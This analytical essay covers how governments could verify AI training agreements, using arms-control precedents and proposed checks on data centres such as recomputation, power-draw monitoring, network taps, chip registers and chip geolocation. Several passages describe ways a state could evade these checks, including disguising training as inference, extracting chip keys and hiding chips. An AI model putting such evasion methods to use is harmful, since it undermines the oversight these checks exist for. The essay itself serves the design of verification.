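In the model, monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but a high rate would make deals harder, because even an honest state might be punished. False alarms could matter for AI if inspectors had to infer a training run from electricity use or data traffic.

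### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a state gains 30 by secretly breaking an agreement if nobody notices, and loses 20 if the other side catches it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating brings on average:

- 30 x (1 - p) - 20 x p = 30 - 50p

This reaches zero at p = 0.6, so cheating brings no expected gain once detection is at least 60% likely. Suppose only inspectors can provide a 60% chance of detection, and the host loses secrets worth 18 by letting them come that close. If the agreement is worth 15 to the host before subtracting that loss, signing would leave it 3 worse off, so it won't sign. If better instruments or stricter rules halve the loss to 9, the host gains 6 and can sign.

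An agreement that only requires states to report their training runs changes several of these numbers. A state that is allowed to train openly has less to gain from hiding a run, say 10 instead of 30. A one-in-three chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating, so inspections could be looser. But reporting is probably worth less to each side than a limit on the other's training, so it justifies less intrusion. If reporting is worth 5, and even the looser inspections expose secrets worth 6, each side is still better off without a deal.

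In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm from losing secrets depends on what the other side could do with the information, so wary partners may tolerate an inspection that enemies would not. The example simplifies this by treating the harm as fixed.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq, for example, had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

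Washington mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide, and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections without the danger to Saddam. That may be too confident, since Iraq planned to resume the programmes, but the recordings are unusually direct evidence that the danger influenced its decisions.

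Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Armies could expand quickly through conscription, and factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, so limits on either would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed its weakness. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France relied on a British promise of help against Germany. A government that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

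The negotiations on the INF Treaty are the best evidence that the trade-off can ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. From 1986 Washington asked instead for checks at the gate of a single factory, as were later carried out at Votkinsk. These checks could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

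That last change was as much political as technical, so it is hard to say how much the new inspection rules achieved by themselves. Coe and Vaynman also chose their own cases. The arms races in those cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that the problem of sharing information matters only once rivals are willing in principle to strike a deal, and finds that willingness missing today. Vaynman's own 2026 book argues that uncertainty after leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

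### Telling military from civilian use

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) ranks weapons technologies on two scales, one of which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the equipment more closely.

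The other scale is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more each inspection can expose that the host wants to keep secret. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about many military and commercial products, while one at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks.

Vaynman and Volpe apply the scales to 24 technologies, some in more than one period. The table gives examples of their findings.

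| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with varied checks | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: no agreements to limit the weapons |

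They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone", because states there need close inspection but cannot accept how much it would reveal. Space technology moved into this corner over time. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American officials trusted US intelligence agencies to recognise such weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. When the two sides discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and Washington refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the information disclosed by inspections might create "an unacceptable risk".

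The scales are less reliable for mixed cases. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, rating both as hard to recognise, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it. That placement matches the different outcomes of the two treaties, but it does not follow from the scores.

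Vaynman's two papers also explain the missile agreements of the 1970s differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on missiles becoming easier to tell apart from space rockets, after the Soviet Union moved its missiles into underground silos but kept launching spacecraft from open pads. Both changes probably helped. The second change suggests that governments could make large training runs easier to check by keeping them in separate buildings from other computing, although companies would lose some flexibility in how they use their chips.

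### Where AI training belongs

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and AI is spreading through both the economy and the armed forces. But this is a forecast, not one of their results, because their test covered only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It left out components and technologies that merely improve weapons, a category that includes much of AI.

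Military and civilian AI training are hard to tell apart. The same training run can produce a model used for both military planning and office work, and the weights reveal little about who will use them. But an agreement could require each side to report every run above a compute threshold, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then measure computation rather than guess at a government's intentions, though they would still have the difficult task of distinguishing training from inference and large runs from small ones.

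Coe and Vaynman mention a similar solution for the interwar powers. A ban on all motor vehicles would have spared inspectors the need to tell army lorries from civilian ones, but it would have done enormous harm to the economy. A duty to report all large training runs would also cover civilian use, but it would do much less harm because companies could keep training models.

Training and the finished models rank differently on the second scale. Few organisations can afford the largest training runs, so inspectors would have few sites to visit, as with nuclear technology. But the finished models have uses almost everywhere, and the same data centres may also serve banks, hospitals or intelligence agencies, so inspectors might learn a great deal from visiting only a few buildings.

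AI training is therefore close to the dead zone, though probably nearer its edge than AI as a whole. The chemical industry is the most hopeful comparison, since it too sells to most of the economy and still accepted inspectors. But few soldiers needed chemical weapons, whereas armed forces are finding new uses for AI. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend regulating how states behave rather than limiting what they possess, because others can observe the effects of behaviour. But other states can then respond only after the damage is done. The planned US-China incident channel fits this advice, and a War on the Rocks article also describes voluntary measures of that kind as more promising than AI arms control.

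### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

The most valuable secret in a data centre is the model. Stored at 16 bits each, the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector could conceivably carry a model out of the building, which would be impossible with a missile.

Training methods are harder to copy in bulk but easier to remember. An engineer who saw how a developer selects data or rewards a model during reinforcement learning might help a competitor get better results from the chips it already has, and searching the engineer on the way out would not prevent this.

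Inspectors who see the number and type of a country's chips can tell how quickly it could train its next model, and possibly how far behind it is. Their visits might also reveal how guards work, where network cables enter or which cooling pumps have no backup, and a rival could use this information to steal the model's weights later or to sabotage the site. Inspection equipment is another risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that one side could place a hidden entry point, or backdoor, in infrastructure that the two develop together.

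Inspectors do not need all of these secrets to do their job. They could hardly check a declared training run without some idea of how many chips it used, but they do not need to take away a copy of the weights. Technology that showed them the chip count without exposing the weights would reduce the harm from inspection, as in the worked example.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. If a future treaty limited all warheads, including those in storage, inspectors would have to confirm whether an object in a container was a warhead or a dummy. Radiation measurements can do this, but they also reveal the warhead's design.

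The older solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement, analyses it inside and shows only whether the object passed, for example with a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device does not leak the measurement, and the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged the light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston say in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard for either side to approve. American, Russian and IAEA specialists developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002 but never used them in treaty inspections.

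The same three scientists proposed a different method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The secret measurement never exists in readable form.

The inspector first picks a reference warhead that is almost certainly genuine, such as one from a deployed missile. This warhead and the one being inspected will both stand in a beam of neutrons, in front of detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the test, the host secretly puts bubbles in each detector that form a negative of the image the genuine warhead would produce.

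Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000 bubbles per detector. At one spot, the beam through a genuine warhead adds 600, so the host puts in 400 beforehand. If the second object is identical, every detector ends up with about 1,000, and the resulting blank picture contains no information about the design. If the second object is a dummy that lets more neutrons through and adds 700, the total is 1,100, well outside the normal random variation of about 32.

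A dishonest host could prepare a second negative to match the dummy. But the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to put behind which object, so the host can't be sure the negatives will match. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A host that cheats also risks revealing its own secrets, because a mismatch leaves a visible pattern.

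The 2014 results were calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory test of the method, with blocks of aluminium and steel in place of warheads. The team compared a reference arrangement with one identical object and four altered ones, measuring each ten times with seven detectors. The method confirmed the matching object without revealing its layout, and could distinguish objects that differed significantly. But the team used only one beam energy and one viewing angle, and no nuclear material.

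No treaty has adopted either information barriers or the zero-knowledge method for confirming warheads. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that past negotiations had concentrated on missiles, bombers and submarines and had not dealt with verifying the warheads themselves, partly because this might expose classified information. New START inspectors counted warheads without testing whether they were genuine. The American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported in 2015 that there had been little progress since the proposal, and little need for it. Researchers are still working on related methods, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) shows, but governments have had no agreement in which to use them.

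The warhead research supports the claim that technology can reduce how much an inspection exposes, at least in a laboratory. The method would not transfer directly to AI because it compares an object with a genuine example, and there is no standard training run to compare against. Confidential checks on AI chips would have to start from the declared run itself, for instance by repeating part of it.

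The problem of trusting the equipment does carry over to AI. The American Physical Society's article includes an argument for developing inspection systems jointly, so that each side can check that it has received the machine it expected. Bucknall and colleagues likewise find that research on verification may be one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on. As a precedent, they mention that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions of the lock were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, but it will be harder to explain equipment that monitors thousands of AI chips without giving away sensitive information.

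## How could a declared data centre be checked without exposing its models?

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips. It reports that 29,000 of them spent 100 days on a training run of 10^26 FLOP, while the other 71,000 processed customers' queries. The other government wants to verify this, but the developer will not let a foreign inspector see its model, data or code.

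Baker and colleagues split this problem into three questions. Did the developer train the model as declared? Does the model have the declared properties, such as a low score on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons? And does the declared work account for everything the site's chips did? Finding data centres that a country never declared is a separate task.

A reporting agreement depends most on accounting for all the chips, since its central violation would be an unreported training run. Inspectors also need to know that the declared work took place, because chips that didn't do it could have been used for a secret run. The model's properties matter only if the governments exchange test results.

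Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", to answer these questions. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and power meters or other sensors combined with recomputation. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle detect violations by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. The framework draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and RAND released it before formal peer review.

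| | Features inside the chips | Network taps | Sensors and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train the model as declared? | Chips sign a record of what they ran | Recorded traffic matches the declared work | Inspectors repeat random parts of the run |
| Does the model have the declared properties? | Chips run agreed tests in a protected mode | Separate, secured chips run the tests | Separate, secured chips run the tests |
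| Does the declared work account for all the chips? | The signed record is complete | No traffic is left unexplained | Running time and power use match the declared work |

### Security features inside the chips

A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software. If both governments approved that software, it could record every job the chip does. At the end of a job, the chip would use a secret key stored inside it to sign a certificate showing, for example, that a certain program and data set produced a certain model. Inspectors would check the certificates without seeing the model's weights.

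A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors test a model they cannot see. The developer supplies its encrypted model, and the inspectors supply their encrypted test questions. The chip decrypts them only for a program that both sides have read in advance, and only a signed score comes out. The developer cannot prepare its model for the questions because it never sees them. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used this feature in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

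Security features built into the chips would reveal more about what they compute than any other technical layer, since the others observe the chips from outside. But the same chip would do the computing and produce the evidence of what it computed, and researchers have repeatedly broken security features of this type. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

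Scale is another difficulty, because a large training run uses thousands of chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Confidential Computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that run on several chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

The worst problem for the United States and China is who made the chips. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have to trust certificates from chips designed by an American company, which could have helped its government forge them. American inspectors would have the same doubt about Huawei's chips in China. Publishing the design would not remove the doubt, because the finished chip might differ from it. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as an unsolved research problem.

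### Repeating part of a training run

Recomputation doesn't require inspectors to trust the developer's chips. It could work as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and records the program and data it used in between.
2. It gives the inspectors a hash of each record. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
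3. The inspectors choose segments of the run at random. The developer can no longer alter its records, because they would not match the hashes.
4. A small cluster of trusted chips loads the weights from the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.
5. The inspectors learn whether the results match.

The developer's secrets enter the trusted cluster, so both sides have to secure it. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies, guards and operates the computers so that it can trust the results. The host controls the space around them. It blocks outside connections, watches the operators and searches them for storage devices as they leave, and it may have to shield the room against radio signals. The cluster can take in a large amount of secret data but can output only a few characters, such as "pass"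 or "fail".

Random selection keeps the amount of work manageable, as it did for missile inspectors. If 1% of the segments are false and the inspectors check 300:

- chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 - 0.99^300 = about 95%

The number of checks needed does not depend on how long the run was. Suppose the developer divides a 100-day run into 30,000 segments of just under five minutes each. Repeating 300 of them takes 1% of the original computation, or 10^24 FLOP, which 290 H100s could do in 100 days. With ten times as many segments, 29 chips could repeat 300 of them in the same time, but the developer would have to save the weights every 29 seconds. Storage would soon become a problem, since 30,000 copies of a model the size of Meta's already fill about 24 million gigabytes.

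Smaller lies are harder to find. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 checks. But for a run of 10^26 FLOP, 0.1% is only 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the lowest threshold considered so far, so a few hundred checks per run would probably be enough.

A harder problem is that computers do not always repeat a training run exactly. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then changes the result slightly. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a cheat might exploit that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes removing the differences, at least for inference. Another method, DiFR, is meant to check a model's answers despite them.

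A developer might also fabricate records of work it never did that still pass a partial repeat. Tests for this exist, but Baker and colleagues count developing better ones among the main open problems. The choice of chips for the trusted cluster raises the question of trust again, because to repeat a run done on Huawei chips, American inspectors would have to use Huawei chips themselves or have the developer convert its code for other chips.

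### Accounting for all the chips

Recomputation can show that the declared work took place, but it can't rule out other work. For that, inspectors need compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues describe several warning signs of hidden work: the declared work took longer than it should have, the chips used more power than the declared work needed, or the detailed pattern of their power use doesn't match that work.

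In the example, inspectors might repeat some segments and conclude that a competent developer would have finished the run in 95 days instead of 100. In the five unexplained days, the 29,000 chips could have performed another 5 x 10^24 FLOP. Breakdowns and poor programming could also account for the lost time, so inspectors have to accept some margin of error.

If they can account for the work of the whole site only to within 5%, then:

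- 5% of 100,000 chips = 5,000 chips
- 5,000 chips x 3.5 x 10^19 FLOP per day x 100 days = about 1.7 x 10^25 FLOP

A hidden run of that size would use about a sixth of 10^26 FLOP, which is still above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The same margin becomes more dangerous over longer periods and at larger sites. The 5,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 580 days, and 5% of a site with a million chips would do so in 58 days.

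Whether inspectors can achieve 5% depends on what they are allowed to see. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss. Every operation uses energy, so a site's energy use limits how many operations its chips can have done. But the energy per operation varies widely. On Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, the most expensive operations measured used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest, mainly because of differences in number format. A meter cannot distinguish a little expensive work from a lot of cheap work. In simplified form, the limit is:

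- hidden operations ≤ (most energy an honest run could have used - energy the declared work really used) / energy per hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With little more than a meter, inspectors might in the worst case miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. This worst case assumes that every unknown favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible in practice. However, the researchers constructed a specific schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity.

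The limit fell to 0.059 when inspectors had much more access, including the ability to repeat the declared work under known operating conditions. This is a share of the chips' peak capacity, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% in the example, which assumes that the chips reach 40% of their peak. If the result held for H100s, the site could hide up to about 5 x 10^25 operations in 100 days, half of a 10^26 run. A power meter alone is therefore far too weak for compute accounting. A meter combined with recomputation might be good enough for a threshold of 10^26, but probably not for a much lower one.

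### Recognising training by its power draw

It is easier to check whether chips that supposedly serve customers, like the 71,000 in the example, are secretly training a model. The pattern of their power draw is more useful for this than the total.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples as it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise from the step that adjusts the model's weights.

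*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested four ways of disguising training as inference. Software prepared for disguises in general, but not for the one being tested, caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. The fourth disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but an additional test raised it to at least 98%.

In Kimpson's own experiment, the monitor learned to recognise the declared work, rather than training, and flagged everything else, so inspectors wouldn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training. On one H200 GPU running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

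The monitor's reliability depends on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left a declared activity out of them, the monitor raised an almost continuous alarm whenever the chip did that activity. This made the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice the problem. When the recordings contained some training, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm during hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made, and later test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves. Warhead inspectors face the same difficulty in proving that their reference warhead is genuine.

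Both experiments used a single chip. Putting a fast probe on each of 100,000 chips would be a large project, and the probes could expose secrets. Kimpson and colleagues note that earlier research had reconstructed the design of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions. A slower meter on the power supply of a whole building would reveal much less.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging data, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm that inference does not produce. A meter that took two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

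Of the eight ways of disguising training in the simulation, only one often kept the meter from detecting it. In its strongest form, this method hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87% of the runs. In a separate experiment with a small model, it took 93% more computation to reach the same result using this method.

These detection rates come from a modelled data centre, not measurements of a real one. Other work with a regular rhythm can cause false alarms, and equipment that smooths a site's power draw might hide the rhythm of training. If the site is also allowed to train small models, the meter will detect those too, but it won't reliably show how large they are. Such a meter would be best suited to checking a simple declaration, such as that no large training run took place at a site this quarter. The developer could support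 that claim without disclosing anything about its models.

### Recording what passes through the cables

A network tap inside the data centre would record a random sample of the data that servers or chips send each other. Software on trusted computers would compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. The comparison could provide strong evidence because the data include intermediate results of the computation.

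The most informative cables are also the hardest to reach. Some connections between chips are part of the same package as the chips, so Baker and colleagues expect that tapping all of them would require manufacturers to redesign or modify proprietary hardware. The developer would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys. Measuring only the amount of traffic would be simpler, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would distinguish training from inference inside a server, since both involve heavy traffic between chips. They also consider letting data flow in only one direction, from the chips that hold a model's early layers to those that hold its later ones. This would obstruct training, which has to send corrections back the other way. However, the restriction would probably need custom network equipment, and it is unclear how easily a developer could get around it.

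Taps could instead cover the cables that connect a site to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for this:

1. The device calculates a hash of every message that enters or leaves the site and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so that it can check that they receive nothing else.
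3. The developer stores the original messages.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The developer takes the matching messages to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work and check that the declared model produced those answers.

The number of checks needed follows from the same calculation as for segments of a training run.

This device would make it difficult to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not prevent the training itself. Anyone who sent out a model the size of Meta's would have to explain a very large number of messages. The device also changes the timing of messages and rewrites some of their technical labels, because someone could hide information in either. It cannot rewrite the text of customers' requests, which may contain anything.

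The design relies on guards to stop people from carrying data out. It offers less protection against a developer that uses a secret model inside the building, for instance for its own research. Detecting this would require additional taps on the internal cables.

### Devices that both sides can trust

Meters and taps raise the same mutual suspicion as the sealed devices for checking warheads, and the host might also fear that they contain a hidden switch for shutting down the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, and perhaps develop it together. The host could watch the devices being made, scan them on arrival and keep them off the internet. The inspectors could seal them and return at random times to check whether anyone had opened them.

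The host could also take some of the devices apart. Suppose the inspectors deliver 200 identical meters, and the host picks 100 at random to dismantle and installs the rest. If ten of the 200 contain a hidden transmitter, the chance that the host dismantles none of the ten is less than 0.1%. But if only one does, the host has a 50% chance of installing it. The method also works only if the host's engineers can recognise a transmitter.

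A hidden weakness could probably be found in a simple power meter. A modern processor is much harder to check, because changing a few of its billions of parts may be enough to create such a weakness. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking processors during design and manufacture, which found that no single method gives enough protection against a highly capable opponent.

Their own device therefore contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Each side relies on some of the parts and uses its own equipment to check the rest. The splitter that links them is a passive optical part that divides a beam of light and runs no software. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the result. This is a more promising answer to mutual suspicion than a chip certified by one country's industry, but so far it exists only as a design.

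The number of devices required is a further obstacle. Precise accounting might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but leave a wider margin of error.

### Pilots and readiness in late 2026

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines recomputation, network taps and the DiFR method on one rack of H200s. It is also working on power analysis, and supplied the chip and sensors for Kimpson's experiment. Another of its projects is memory wipes, which would prove that a chip has erased its stored data, so that a developer could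 not keep a secret model there between jobs.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is trying to find out how such tools fail. It has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team attacks the system. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. Amodo's account of the two projects does not yet include results.

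The experiments used a few racks, far short of 100,000 chips. Most of the recent ones are reported in preprints by a small, overlapping group of researchers. Baker, who led the RAND paper, is a co-author of two of the power studies, and Kulp worked on both the RAND paper and the H200 experiment. The results are encouraging, but teams with no stake in the methods still need to try to break them.

Estimates of how long this will take differ partly because they refer to different stages. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots, then having the best available experts, possibly including intelligence agencies, attack the systems, and only then starting mass production. They expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until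 the research has advanced substantially. Harack and colleagues at Oxford think five years of serious work are necessary, which seems realistic for the whole process.

This research has received little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one of the main approaches, tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips. They expected a 2025 programme to provide another $2 million to $10 million for related work; $10 million would buy about 330 H100 chips.

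The two governments could still prepare for recomputation before the equipment is ready. Inspectors can check a past run only if the developer saved its weights, data and program at the time and handed over hashes of them before anyone chose which segments to test. Hashes take very little computation to produce and reveal nothing about the model. If developers began depositing hashes now and kept the files, inspectors could test today's declarations once a trusted cluster is built.

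## How could hidden training be found?

Even perfect checks at every declared data centre would miss a training run elsewhere. To rule that out, a government has to look for a site that may not exist. It can try to account for every AI chip, search for the buildings and their power supply, or rely on people who know about the site.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. They find that the proposals focus mostly on chips inside known facilities and much less on finding hidden facilities. As the computation needed to build a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

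### Following chips from the factory

A data centre can be almost anywhere, but its chips come from very few factories. Besides TSMC, which makes most of the processors, Koopmanschap and Barten name three companies that produce the fast memory advanced AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and one, ASML, that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. A register of chips could work like this:

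1. The factory reports the serial number of every AI chip it makes.
2. Each company that tests, packages or sells the chip reports the transfer.
3. The buyer reports which data centre the chip goes to.
4. Inspectors visit some sites at random and compare the chips there with the register.

Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach over searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because several small sites could share one training run.

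A register that starts today leaves out chips already sold. Scher and colleagues propose looking for these in the sales records of manufacturers and distributors from the past few years. They argue that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for a Chinese programme that uses Nvidia chips but less so for one that uses Huawei chips, because Beijing has power over both Huawei and the buyer.

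### How many chips are there?

Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete about 34 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

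Epoch AI's count gives only an upper limit for the American stock of chips, which would be about 19 million if every chip not attributed to China were American. Some of those chips would be in American companies' data centres abroad.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the think tank IFP estimates China's computing power at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. That includes domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese users rent from foreign cloud companies, so about 3.6 million would be in China itself. IFP also estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training as China. Sixteen times 4.6 million is about 74 million, which is hard to reconcile with 20.2 million chips worldwide unless the ratio measures something narrower than the two countries' whole stocks.

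Estimates of China's domestic chip production also conflict. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) cites the market research firm IDC's count of 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. But ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu claims his company already outsells Nvidia in China, though he admits that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Huawei's chips are also less powerful than Nvidia's, so chip counts overstate its share of computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's output will have roughly 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

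Smuggling adds another error to the manufacturer's records. A smuggler typically buys through a company in a third country, so the records include the chip but list the wrong location for it.

These uncertainties matter because a hidden site needs only a tiny share of the total. Taking IFP's figure for China:

- 29,000 chips / 3.6 million chips = about 0.8%

A hidden site would need 29,000 chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. Inspectors would have to know China's chip stock to within 0.8% to rule out one such site, and an error of 5% would leave room for six. The United States would find it even harder to prove that it was hiding nothing, because 29,000 chips are only about 0.15% of its stock of 19 million.

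A good register would stop this gap from growing. IFP expects the computing power available to China to almost double by the end of 2027, so chips missing from the starting count would become a smaller share of the total. But the missing chips could still do as much computation as before until they wore out.

Inspectors in China would not see chips that Chinese users rent in foreign clouds. IFP expects those users to rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s abroad by the end of 2027. An agreement would have to settle whether the developer's government, the cloud company's government or the host country declares a training run on such chips.

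### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can also help to prove its location. Servers in known places send the chip a message, it signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the servers measure how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 km and the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. The operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot speed the reply up to make the chip seem closer.

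This requires no visits and reveals only the chip's rough location, so it is easier for a host to accept than inspections. But the *Summary* by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips. The attacker could then install the key in an ordinary computer at the declared site and move the chip elsewhere. The method also cannot distinguish between two data centres in the same city, and it covers only registered chips. It would be most useful for detecting that declared chips had left the country.

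### What a satellite can see

The roughly 30,000 H100s in the earlier example draw about 20 megawatts by themselves, and servers and network equipment add a lot to that. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, or 45 megawatts for 30,000. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a site with the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 36 megawatts for 30,000, though the site uses Google's own chips. A hidden site of this size would need roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes.

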